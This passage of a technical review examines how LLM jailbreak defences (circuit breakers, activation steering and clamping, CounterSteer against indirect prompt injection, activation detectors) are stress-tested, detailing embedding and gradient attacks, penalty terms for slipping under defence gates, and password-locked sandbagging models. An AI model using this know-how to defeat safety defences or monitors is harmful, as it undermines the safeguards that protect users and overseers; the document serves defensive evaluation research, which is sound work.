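| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Multilingual | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
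| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activation attack | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The protection seemed to reduce the models' usefulness only slightly. Mistral's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, fell from 7.60 to 7.53, while Llama-3's refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. R2D2 did well against GCG, the attack used in its training, but poorly against PAIR and TAP-Transfer. Zou and colleagues took this contrast as evidence that circuit breakers generalise to unseen attacks and that adversarial training doesn't. They called the embedding attack an unrealistically strong threat model but also offered it as a proxy for worst-case assumptions about an attacker, which made the low figures of 15.7% and 9.6% look impressive.

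In hindsight, the table contains signs that the embedding attack was searching badly. On the protected Mistral, PAIR and TAP-Transfer both succeeded more often than it did, although they work only with text. The comparison isn't exact, because PAIR can rewrite the whole request while the embedding attack only adds to it. But Athalye and colleagues had listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones as a symptom of failing gradients in image classifiers. The embedding attack also failed on about a fifth of the requests to the undefended Llama-3, where prefilling did better without any optimisation.

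### Three weaknesses in the test

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the circuit-breaker results because earlier work on continuous inputs had a rule that an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed. They used Zou and colleagues' code, models and evaluation script, and changed three parts of the embedding attack. They did no tuning and kept the original learning rate (step size).

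One change was to replace the original optimiser with signed gradient descent. The original attack moved each number in proportion to its gradient, and its success depended heavily on the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, a gradient of 2 moves a number by 0.002, but a gradient of 0.0001 moves it by only a ten-millionth. Signed gradient descent uses only the gradient's sign, so it moves both by 0.001. In the 2023 experiments on Llama-2, which had no circuit breakers, successful attacks took about ten times as many steps without the sign. The original optimiser was therefore weak in general. It succeeded on most requests against the undefended models but not against the protected ones, and this difference appeared in the table as robustness.

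The original attack also had a poor starting point, a row of repeated letters. Schwinn and Geisler found that the models would produce the target opening and then continue with more of the same letter, so the attack met its objective without producing anything harmful. They started instead from a meaningful English instruction, which they report was the first one they tried. Together with the new optimiser, this raised the success rate to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama-3 without using more compute. They don't report the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

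Finally, the original test judged a single output for each request. Schwinn and Geisler generated 20 answers per request, one after every five steps of the attack, and counted the request as broken if any of them was harmful. The success rate reached 100% on both models. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts. But judging only the end of a search also suits this objective poorly, since the vectors that make the opening most probable don't necessarily lead to the best answer. *Soft Prompt Threats*, an earlier paper by Schwinn and colleagues, had already found that vectors from the last step often worked less well than earlier ones.

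HarmBench's judge seems unlikely to have inflated the attack success rate by wrongly calling outputs harmful. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random outputs from the models and found one such error, though other outputs for the same request were harmful. They also found three harmful outputs among 20 that the judge had called harmless.

### How much of the original claim survives

The same attack also reached 100% on three models without circuit breakers: Llama-2-7B's chat version, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler stress that the vulnerability isn't specific to this defence. The result also means their strongest test can't measure whether circuit breakers help at all, because a defence that made the attack somewhat harder would score the same as no defence.

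The re-test doesn't give matching figures for the undefended models, which makes the intermediate figures of 57.2% and 51.7% less informative. The nearest comparison comes from *Soft Prompt Threats*, where an attack on undefended Llama-2 succeeded on 68.5% of requests when only the first affirmative response counted and on 100% when any output could count. That test is only a rough guide because it used a different model and measured success by checking for refusal phrases. It suggests that circuit breakers may hinder the attack a little, but far less than the fall from 80.4% to 9.6% implied.

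Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that the rule about unlimited attacks may not transfer easily to language models. An unlimited attacker is certain to succeed on images, but there is no comparable guarantee for harmful text. A model that had never learned to write harmful text could resist every possible input, and a success rate near zero would then be correct. Zou and colleagues had made a similar claim about circuit breakers, describing them as removing the model's ability to produce harmful output rather than just blocking particular attacks.

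The rule was therefore a reason to re-examine the defence, and the successful attacks then proved that it had failed. They aimed only to produce an affirmative opening, and the protected models wrote the harmful remainder themselves, so the models still had the ability and some inputs could trigger it. This refutes the broad version of the attack-agnostic argument, in which harmful processing breaks down whatever the input. It may still be true that such inputs are hard to find with ordinary text.

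Embedding attacks can also test whether training removed knowledge from a model or only made it harder to extract. Schwinn and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of 55 questions about them correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best embedding attack recovered correct answers to 30.9%, counting a question as answered if any of several outputs was right.

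### What the failure implies for attacks in text

A hosted chat service accepts text, so its users can't submit arbitrary vectors. They also can't work out the vectors on an open model and reuse them on another, because each model has its own embedding space. Schwinn and Geisler agree with Zou and colleagues that the threat model is unrealistically strong for proprietary models, but they defend the attack as a sanity check on claims of robustness and say it is a realistic threat to models with public weights.

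A model that is robust to arbitrary embedding vectors would also be robust to text of the same length, just as robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box ones. The reverse does not hold, because the vectors that break a model may lie far from any real token. A successful embedding attack therefore removes one strong argument that the model is safe against text attacks, but it does not show that a text attack exists.

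Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, later trained their own circuit breakers on Gemma 2 9B and found that they weakened a token search much more than an embedding attack. The embedding attack succeeded on 95.3% of requests without the defence and 93.7% with it. The token search, PEZ, follows gradients in the same space but snaps the vectors to the nearest real tokens each time it runs the model. Its success rate fell from 57.1% to 22.2%. On Llama 3.1 8B the defence did better against the embedding attack, lowering its success rate from 93.8% to 65.6%.

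These PEZ results show why a tester shouldn't use an embedding success rate to predict the text success rate. They are weak evidence of how well better text attacks would work, because PEZ is only one way of finding token strings, and the later text attacks by Nasr and colleagues did much better against circuit breakers.

Embedding attacks may be more useful for comparing models. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* tested 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained in various ways, including rerouting, to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology. Versions that were more vulnerable to embedding attacks, or to attacks on activations at later layers, also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks that the training hadn't covered. The researchers optimised each attack to work across all prompts, to ensure that it recovered knowledge rather than dictated answers.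 At least for this type of knowledge, the correlation supports using embedding attacks to screen candidate models, since they take much less compute than text attacks.

Models that accept images complicate the claim that users can supply only discrete tokens, because an image is a continuous input that the model converts into vectors and processes alongside the text. Zou and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps on images given to a version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open model that reads both images and text, and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 32/255. On 133 harmful requests, circuit breakers cut compliance from 91.0% to 14.3%. Schwinn and Geisler re-tested only the text models, but given their results, 14.3% is best read as the result of one attack. An attacker would still need gradients to optimise the image, or would have to rely on an image made for an open model also working on the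 hosted one.

### Training against continuous attacks

The ease of searching over vectors also helps defenders. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training needs a fresh attack for every batch, which is very expensive if each attack is a token search. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack the embeddings instead. For a harmful request x with a safe answer s and a harmful answer u, the training step first finds the small disturbance δ that makes u most probable, and then adjusts the weights θ to lower

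−log p(s | E(x) + δ) + log p(u | E(x) + δ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token i

The first term rewards the safe answer and the second penalises the harmful one. In their main method, CAT, a third term trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. They set ε between 5% and 10% of the average embedding's length, so training covers only a small neighbourhood of each request, not the unlimited attack used on circuit breakers.

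Producing one adversarial example this way took 10 forward and 10 backward passes, whereas R2D2's token search took 2,565 forward and 5 backward. Over the whole of training, it took at least 299 times fewer passes. The protection extended to text attacks not used in training. On the Zephyr-7B model, PAIR's success rate was 10% after CAT, against 40% for R2D2. After training with a second method, CAPO, no GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR attacks succeeded against Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. Repeating CAPO on another model without the attack did not improve robustness, so the gain came from the attack rather than the extra training.

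The tests used only 40 HarmBench requests because text attacks take so much compute, and an attack that failed on all 40 could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. PAIR also kept a high success rate on two of the models trained with CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attack and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies only four data points, all variants of one model.

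Xhonneux and colleagues also found that a model can look robust because it has learned to refuse a style of sentence. The harmful training requests were mostly phrased as commands, so R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked more politely. Harmful requests also succeeded when phrased politely. Usual tests of general ability missed the problem because they leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, and the model didn't refuse in this way without it. They added a set of 40 harmless commands, on which CAT refused far less often than R2D2.

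Other methods perturb activations instead of embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) splits a model into its lower layers f and remaining layers g, then trains g(f(x) + δ) to behave well under the worst δ that PGD can find within a fixed limit on its length. This aims to expose harmful behaviour that no known prompt triggers. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a later study of open models, combined this method with circuit breakers and attacked six layers at each training step. The combination performed about as well overall as circuit breakers alone, though it tended to resist some input attacks better.

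Small disturbances around the original request may not cover a text attack that rewrites it completely. *MixAT* (2025) therefore rewrites requests first and applies continuous disturbances to the rewritten versions. It reports better resistance than CAT to both GCG and persuasive rewording. Theorists have begun to explain why training on continuous disturbances also protects against text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis based on how models learn from examples in their prompts, and a 2025 result on attacks that append tokens to a request. The 2025 result is that training against suffixes of one length can protect against longer suffixes, whose length grows with the square of the training length.

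Easley and Farquhar's method, AdLIRA, places attacker and defender inside the same network. It trains the middle third of the layers to treat a harmful instruction like a similar harmless one, then trains the first third to find new internal forms of the instruction that restore the harmful behaviour, and repeats the cycle. Against AdLIRA, their embedding attack succeeded on 49.2% of requests on Gemma and 28.1% on Llama 3.1, well below its rates against circuit breakers. PEZ succeeded on 1.5% of requests on Gemma.

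These are among the best reported results against an attacker who controls the embeddings, which is also a reason for caution. An unlimited attack that fails half the time is the kind of result that made Schwinn and Geisler suspicious. Easley and Farquhar also set a minimum size for the attack's steps, and the attack's strength depends on that minimum. The comparison with circuit breakers under the same attack is informative, but the absolute figures need an independent test.

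### When the attacker has the weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can supply vectors as easily as text, so the embedding attack is one of several practical options for them, not just a theoretical worst case. They can also leave out any steering rule, clamp or detector that runs as separate code. Circuit breakers and adversarial training are built into the downloaded weights, so a useful test of them measures how much work it takes to undo or avoid their effect.

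Embedding attacks may need little compute. Schwinn and colleagues compared them with fine-tuning as ways of removing the safety training from an undefended Llama-2. They optimised a single block of vectors on a quarter of a set of harmful requests and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning reached a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps. The embedding attack matched that after 30 steps and reached 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory and left the weights unchanged.

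Rerouting did well against text attacks in the biology experiments but poorly against attackers who could alter the model. The original Llama-3-8B answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. After rerouting it answered 26% correctly, about what guessing would give, and the best of five input attacks raised accuracy only to 28%. The best of six attacks on the activations or weights raised it to 66%. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that fine-tuning for 16 steps or fewer could undo leading methods of this kind. A developer about to publish a model's weights would have missed nearly all of the remaining risk by testing only with prompts.

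Rerouting held up better in a more recent study. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) examines models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. On a model with only the password lock, a fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After the researchers added circuit breakers, the same edit recovered none of it, and fine-tuning and the other methods they tried recovered at most 19%. They attribute this to rerouting acting every time the model runs, so that later layers disrupt whatever a fixed edit restores in earlier ones. They limit the claim to the methods they tested and note that embedding attacks, which fit new vectors to each input, do break circuit breakers.

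The contrast with the biology results may come from differences in the models, tasks and fine-tuning. A failed attempt at fine-tuning is also no more conclusive than any other failed attack. How success was measured could matter too. Rerouting works by corrupting longer stretches of text, and in the 2026 experiments a test that needed only a single letter as an answer didn't trigger it, so such a test can exaggerate how much usable ability an attacker has recovered. The biology experiments scored multiple-choice answers, so the return to 66% shows that the knowledge was accessible again, but it is weaker evidence that the model could explain it in coherent prose.

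## White-box tests that include the steering or clamping step

Steering rules and clamps matter mainly when a company hosts the model and keeps them switched on, so a useful white-box test attacks the model with them running. Testers can easily make the attack too weak, either by optimising inputs on the undefended model and then trying them on the defended one, or by attacking the defended model with a loss designed for undefended models. In both cases, the success rate can be low even though inputs that break the defence exist.

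### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose an activation h consists of two numbers, and the defence acts on the direction v = (1, 0). It computes s = v·h, which here is just the first number, and removes that component when s exceeds a threshold τ = 1:

h′ = h − s·v if s > τ, otherwise h′ = h

The rest of the model produces a harmful answer whenever h′₁, the first number in h′, is at least 0.8. The attacker minimises the loss L = −h′₁.

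The attack starts from h = (3, 2). Since s is 3, the gate is on, the model receives h′ = (0, 2), and the answer is harmless. To find out how to change h, the attacker needs the Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how each number in h′ responds to each number in h. With the gate on, the Jacobian is

I − vvᵀ, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1)

where I is the table that would leave everything unchanged and vvᵀ is the part that belongs to v. The gradient of the loss with respect to h′ is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by the Jacobian gives (0, 0). Moving the first number to 2.9 or 3.1 makes no difference, because the defence sets it to zero in either case.

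Yet h = (0.9, 2) breaks the defence. It gives s = 0.9, so the gate stays off and the model receives 0.9, which is enough for a harmful answer. Neither kind of weak attack finds this value of h. An attack on the bare model pushes the first number up from 3, because larger is always better there, and the resulting input triggers the gate. An attack on the defended model with the ordinary loss stays at 3, because that loss is flat along v.

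The attacker can restore the signal by adding a penalty on s:

L + λ · max(0, s − (τ − ε))

With ε = 0.1, the penalty has a slope of λ along v whenever s is above 0.9. If each step lowers s by 0.3, the attack reaches 0.9 in seven steps. In this example λ must be greater than 1, because once the gate is off, the original loss pulls s back up with a slope of 1.

The defence would be sound if a harmful answer required a first number of at least 1.2, because the model would receive either zero or a number no greater than 1. The two weak attacks would still fail, so their failure doesn't show whether a defence is sound or has a gap just below its threshold.

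Real models are easier to attack. Removing one direction, v, from an activation of 4,096 numbers leaves 4,095 directions through which gradients still pass, and an attack changes tokens or pixels rather than the activation itself. Losing the gradient along v matters most when v carries much of the difference between refusing and complying, as the defender intends.

### Including the defence in the loss

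Written more generally, the attacker minimises

L_harm(F_def(x)) + λ · P(x)

Here F_def is the model with the defence running, L_harm is the usual attack loss, and P(x) measures how strongly the defence acts on input x. If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect. If it is too large, the search may find inputs that don't trigger the defence but produce harmless answers. A tester should therefore try several values of λ, including zero, because some inputs may produce harmful answers even when the defence acts on them.

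Another option is to keep the real gate in the forward pass and use a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, as BPDA does for image classifiers. In the example, replacing the gate with the ramp σ(s − τ) gives h′₁ a slope of about −0.2 at s = 3, which correctly indicates that lowering s would help. However, the ramp flattens far from the threshold, so its slope is practically zero at s = 20, while the penalty's slope is the same at any distance.

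Steering and clamping can reproduce all three causes of obfuscated gradients. A hard gate shatters the gradient because its output jumps at the threshold. Noise added to the activations makes the gradient random, but the attacker can average it over many draws, as in expectation over transformation (EOT). A clamp comes closest to a vanishing gradient. For example, a floor of 5 along the direction v raises components of 3, 3.1 and 4 to 5, so the gradient along v is zero below the floor.

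A cap hides less useful gradient information from the attacker than a gate does. The gate in the example lets through a component of 0.9 but removes one of 3, so the attacker must cross a region with no gradient to reach a useful input. A cap that sets a floor of 5 also removes the gradient below 5, but this doesn't hinder the attacker, because no input can bring the capped component below 5. Testers still need to check whether harmful answers exist with the component at 5 or above, and they can use gradients from the other directions to search for them.

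Constant steering doesn't mask gradients, because the Jacobian of h + αv with respect to h is the identity. An ordinary loss therefore works as long as the tester includes the steering step. An attack optimised on the unsteered model can still fail, because the later layers receive h + αv instead of the h it was optimised for.

### JRS-Rem and the image patch

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, built a defence very close to the two-number example. The defence, JRS-Rem, protects vision-language models, which answer questions about an image and a text together. Adding a picture to a harmful request often makes these models comply when they would have refused the text alone. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the activations from a refusing state to a complying one, and JRS-Rem removes that shift.

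The direction d is the unit vector pointing from the average activation for 50 refused requests to the average for 50 answered ones. At run time, the defence processes the request with and without the image and subtracts one activation from the other. The component of that difference along d is s. If s is more than 0.2 times the length of the difference, the defence replaces h with h − s·d.

Since s measures only what the image adds, the subtraction returns the component along d to its text-only value. While the gate is on, the attacker cannot change that component at that layer by altering the image, and the Jacobian is again I − ddᵀ.

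The choice of direction matters. HADES is a set of harmful requests with matching images. On the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing the shift along d reduced the attack success rate on HADES from 84.9% to 12.4%. Removing an equally large component along a random direction left it at 84.2%.

For the adaptive test, Wei and colleagues gave the attacker the model, the directions, the threshold and the removal rule. The attacker replaced the top quarter of each image with a patch whose pixels could take any value. A single patch had to work on all 100 requests. The attacker optimised it with 3,000 steps of signed PGD, using a loss that rewarded affirmative openings and penalised shifts above 0.18, just under the threshold. Gradients passed through the removal step, using a smooth approximation of the gate.

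| Patch optimised against | Tested on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | Undefended model | 79.0% |
| Undefended model | JRS-Rem | 12.0% |
| JRS-Rem, λ = 0.1 | JRS-Rem | 14.0% |
| JRS-Rem, λ = 1 | JRS-Rem | 6.0% |
| JRS-Rem, λ = 10 | JRS-Rem | 12.0% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that optimising against the defence gives only a limited advantage in this setting. The loss is well designed, but they never show that the attack works. Without any patch, the same kind of image succeeded on 84.9% of requests against the undefended model and 12.4% against the defended one. Those figures come from a larger sample, and the patch may cover part of the picture that had helped the attacker. Still, the patch optimised on the undefended model did no better against that model than the unpatched image. The rise from 12.0% to 14.0% is therefore a difference between two attacks that have not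 been shown to have any effect.

Requiring one patch to work on every request also weakens the attack, since an attacker with full access could make a separate patch for each. But scoring the patch on the examples used to optimise it favours the attacker, so this can't explain the low figures. It also means the test doesn't measure how well the patch would work on new requests.

Wei and colleagues report no loss curves, repeated starts or second type of attack, and they don't say whether the penalty brought the shifts below the threshold. The success rate shows no clear trend across the three values of λ, and a difference of two successes in 100 could easily be due to chance. Wei and colleagues use the highest of the three results, 14%. An attacker could try all three patches on each request, and the combined rate would be between 14% and 32%, depending on how much the successes overlap.

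Their threshold experiments suggest that avoiding the gate may not be the most promising approach. With the threshold set to zero, so the defence removed every positive shift, the success rate on HADES without a patch was still 11.4%, compared with 12.4% at the usual setting. Nearly all the remaining successes therefore got past the removal itself. A run through the defended model with λ = 0 and a separate patch for each request would directly test whether an attacker can exploit this.

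A better attack might still benefit from avoiding the gate. In another experiment, adding half the typical jailbreak shift to the activations of refused requests turned 67.7% of them into jailbreaks, so a partial shift can be enough. It isn't clear whether an image can shift activations that far while staying under the threshold. The small rise in the adaptive test is at least as likely to be due to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

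### A learned steering field on Mistral

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, replaced the fixed direction with one that depends on the activation. They trained a small neural network f that assigns a score to any activation and gives higher scores to those of refused requests. At run time the defence repeatedly moves the activation uphill:

h ← h + η∇f(h)

It takes 20 steps, with η = 0.2 on Mistral-7B. Training makes f nearly flat around harmless activations and steep around those of jailbreaks, so the activations of ordinary requests should hardly move.

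Chen and colleagues trained f without jailbreak prompts. They took activations from harmful requests that the model had refused and searched for directions that would turn the refusals into compliance. They favoured directions that produced activations the current f corrected poorly, updated f to correct them, and repeated the process. Like adversarial training, this method uses a search for hard cases to design the steering rule, but the search covers only activations that a linear shift can reach, not every activation a prompt could cause.

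They then ran two adaptive versions of GCG, the token-swapping attack, on the defended Mistral model. The plain version used the ordinary loss with the steering running. The steering-aware version added a penalty on ‖∇f‖² to find suffixes where the correction would be weak. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which uses a judge model to rate how harmful and useful each answer is. The figures are average scores, not the share of requests for which the attack succeeded.

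| Setting | StrongREJECT score | Final attack loss |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 63.34% | 0.33 |
| Steering, non-adaptive attack | 7.10% | – |
| Steering, adaptive GCG | 12.55% | 0.96 |
| Steering, steering-aware GCG | 15.54% | 0.82 |

The score more than doubled when the attacker took the defence into account, but it was still about a quarter of the score without the defence. Chen and colleagues interpret this as showing that the defence retains robustness under a stronger threat model.

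The final losses suggest that the plain attack had not converged. The steering-aware run minimised the same loss plus a non-negative penalty, yet it finished lower, at 0.82 compared with 0.96. This means that, on average, there were suffixes with a loss of 0.82 or less that the plain run did not find. More steps or restarts might have raised the plain run's result above 12.55% without any knowledge of the steering field, and there's no evidence that the steering-aware run had converged either.

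The penalty also has a technical weakness because Chen and colleagues built f from ReLU units, which makes it piecewise linear. For example, a single unit, max(0, 2h), has a slope of 2 for positive h and 0 for negative h. Its squared slope is therefore 4 or 0 and changes only at h = 0, so the gradient of ‖∇f‖² is zero almost everywhere. A hard gate has the same problem. So does the plain attack, because its gradient treats the 20 corrections as a fixed shift and contains no information about how to make them smaller.

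GCG partly avoids this problem. It uses gradients only to shortlist token swaps, then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the best. The penalty can therefore influence the final choice, but it contributes almost nothing to the shortlist. An obvious next test would be to use a smooth version of f for the gradient and keep the real f in the forward pass.

Both adaptive attacks belong to the GCG family, and Chen and colleagues ran them on only one of their three models. The adaptive result is good evidence that the non-adaptive figure was too low, but it doesn't establish 15.54% as the worst case. The defence also raised Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 1.7% to 20.7%.

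### CounterSteer and attackers of increasing strength

*CounterSteer*, by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, reports the most varied adaptive tests of a steering defence. The defence protects AI agents, which call tools such as an email reader and act on the results, against indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in an email or web page for an agent to fetch.

CounterSteer looks for a direction that distinguishes cases where the model follows a hidden instruction from cases where it ignores one. It subtracts that direction from the activations of every token in a tool's output, then rescales the result to its original length:

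h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ the typical spread of activations along it, and α the strength. The edit applies to everything the tools return, so there's no gate for an attacker to avoid. It is also smooth, so the steering step is unlikely to cause gradient masking. Russinovich tested causation as well as correlation before accepting a direction. Subtracting the direction had to make a model follow hidden instructions less often, and adding it had to make the model follow them more often. One of the five models already followed them every time, so adding the direction could not increase its rate.

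The attackers ranged from people who had never encountered the defence to one who had the exact steering vector and its strength. These are the main results on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Attack | Without CounterSteer | With CounterSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of texts from a public red-team contest | 128 of 2,052 | 0 of 2,052 |
| GCG through the attacker's own reconstruction of the defence | 5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
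| GCG through the exact deployed vector | 22 of 52 | 2 of 52 |
| AutoDojo, which rewrites injections after watching the live agent | 67.3% | 17.5% |
| Search over 24 wordings, aimed at one value in a tool call | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 |

The replay is a static test, since the contestants had written their texts for other systems. In the reconstruction test, Russinovich assumed an attacker who follows the published recipe on the public weights. The resulting vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.974 with the real one, which supports the view that a steering direction is hard to keep secret.

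The test with the exact vector uses the strongest threat model, but its attack is not convincing. On the undefended agent, injections with the optimised suffixes succeeded in 22 of 52 cases, while the same injections without suffixes succeeded in 26. Russinovich optimised the suffixes against the defended agent, so they would not necessarily help on the undefended one, but the comparison still doesn't show that optimisation made the injections more effective. He draws the same conclusion about gradient attacks aimed at single values, which never did better than plain injection. He attributes that failure to a limit in how the attack was constructed and says it does not certify robustness.

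AutoDojo gives better evidence because it doesn't rely on gradients and its rewriting made attacks more successful against other defences. It starts from four fixed injections and rewrites them for up to six rounds. Against CounterSteer, the starting texts succeeded 14.7% of the time, and rewriting added 2.8 percentage points. Rewriting added about 7 points against each of the two strongest rival defences, so the small gain against CounterSteer is less likely to mean that the rewriting is useless, although six rounds is fairly few. On Qwen3-30B, the other model that Russinovich tested in depth, CounterSteer reduced AutoDojo's success rate from 73.0% to 18.8%.

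Another attack targeted the rescaling step. If hidden text could make its activations much longer, the fixed subtraction would change their direction less. Lengthening the activations by 25% inside the model restored one type of attack, but the best text Russinovich found lengthened them by only about 1%. This kind of test is useful because it starts from a way the defence could fail and measures how close an attacker can get to it.

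He admits that CounterSteer is weak against what he calls parameter manipulation, in which the agent calls the right tool but gives it a value chosen by the attacker, such as a different account number. A simple search over wordings succeeded on 13 of 18 samples, compared with 3 of 18 when the goal was to make the agent call a different tool. CounterSteer lowered the success rate of individual attempts from 70.8% to 30.3%, but that was not enough to stop most attacks when the attacker had 24 attempts per sample.

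Russinovich traced the problem to where the decision shows up in the model. Probes reading the injected text scored 0.527 at predicting whether the model would adopt the attacker's value, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Probes reading the model's activations as it wrote the value scored between 0.824 and 0.903. The defence edits only the tool's output, so it may act too early. But steering during generation as well reduced the count only from 13 to 11.

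Other defences that do not change the model's weights did worse on the same search, failing on 17 or 18 of the 18 samples. SecAlign, a fine-tuned model, failed on only one, but it had been trained on the same families of wording, so the comparison favours it.

The threat model leaves out cases where the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document, because obeying them is arguably correct. This exclusion affects the figures. On AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, every attack that succeeded against the defended gpt-oss-20b fell in this category, and the other 141 attacks all failed. A company deploying the defence would still need some other protection for such tasks.

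*CounterSteer* also lists attacks that Russinovich didn't run. One is text optimised to have a low component along d, the closest equivalent to the penalty used against JRS-Rem. Two of the five models have had no adaptive tests. The evidence is therefore strongest for the narrow claim that, on two models, the defence makes it much harder for hidden instructions to take over an agent's choice of tool.

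### Steering and capping tested on fixed prompts

Many steering and clamping results do not include a test against adaptive attackers. A prominent example is activation capping along the "assistant" direction, which Lu and colleagues presented in January 2026. They measured its reduction of nearly 60% in harmful responses on existing persona jailbreaks.

About two in five of the harmful responses remained with the cap in place. Harmful answers can therefore occur while the cap is holding the component within its range, and an attacker could start from the prompts that produced them. A white-box test could run an ordinary optimisation attack through all the capped layers, since a floor removes little of the information the attacker needs. If the success rate hardly rose above the rate for fixed prompts, the tester would have to show that the same attack worked well on the uncapped model.

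Fixed prompts are especially likely to make a defence look stronger than it is when they resemble the data used to build it. Chen and colleagues showed this with AlphaSteer, which computes a correction from each input, by training it on Mistral using only GCG jailbreaks. Its StrongREJECT score (lower is better) was 8.78% on GCG but averaged 32.29% across five other types of attack. After training on all six types, the score for one of those five, TAP, fell from 41.26% to 7.20%.

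Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested ShiftDC, an earlier defence for vision-language models. They derived its direction partly from harmful requests in MM-SafetyBench. On LLaVA, ShiftDC reduced the attack success rate from 81.4% to 45.7% on MM-SafetyBench, but only from 84.9% to 72.9% on HADES. The gap between the two collections was smaller on another model, and Wei and colleagues may not have tuned ShiftDC as well as their own method.

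A defence that does well on existing tests can also still do little to stop an attacker with different access. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2026) reports that steering the activations of models hardened against jailbreaks raised their harmfulness scores from 6% to at least 50%, and in most cases to above 70%.

*CounterSteer* lists several closely related agent defences whose developers had not reported testing them against an attacker who knew about the defence. Most use a probe to decide when to intervene. Russinovich reimplemented one of them, AGRI, which adds a passage to the model's reasoning when its probe detects an injection. On gpt-oss-20b, AutoDojo succeeded against AGRI 14.3% of the time, slightly less often than against CounterSteer, but AGRI reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary tasks much more than CounterSteer did.

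In many of AGRI's failures, the probe detected the injection and the defence added its passage, but the model still followed the hidden instruction. A tester who records only the final success rate can't distinguish these failures from attacks that avoided the probe, which need a different fix. Recording whether the gate fired on each successful attack would separate the two, and would also show whether a penalty on the gate had worked as intended.

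## Testing detectors that read activations

An attack on a detector succeeds only when a single attempt produces harmful output and raises no alarm. The model's answer alone can't show whether this happened, because the detector leaves the answer unchanged and only decides whether to raise an alarm. The operator can withhold a harmful answer that the detector flags, and a harmless answer needs no alarm.

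### Scoring the output and the alarm together

As before, let S be 1 when the judge finds the output harmful. Let D be 1 when the detector flags the exchange. The attack success rate is then

(1/N) Σ S(q, A(q)) · (1 − D(q, A(q)))

An attack succeeds only if it obtains harmful output and avoids the detector on the same request, so testers can't calculate its success rate from separate figures for the model and the detector. Suppose an attack obtains harmful output on 60 of 100 requests and avoids the detector on 40. The success rate is 40% if those 40 are all among the 60, and zero if they are the 40 that produced harmless answers. Multiplying the two rates gives 24%, but this assumes they are independent, and an adaptive attacker tries to meet both conditions at once.

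The attack success rate also means little without a false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. A detector that flags everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. The operator sets the false-positive rate by choosing the detector's threshold. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would interrupt 10,000 of them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, recommend reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

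Many papers instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of attacks caught against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC covers every threshold, including ones no operator would use, so a detector can have an AUC close to 1 and still miss many attacks at an acceptable false-positive rate.

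### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from seven papers, against three kinds of attacker. The first didn't know that the detector existed. The second had full access to it. The third knew the detector's design and how it had been trained, but had neither the trained detector nor the exact training data, so it had to attack a copy it trained itself and hope that the attack would also work on the original.

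Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had claimed, even when the attacker ignored them, because the attack was stronger than the ones in the original tests. An attacker with full access got past all ten. Some detectors forced the attacker to make larger changes to the image, but on CIFAR-10 those changes were still invisible.

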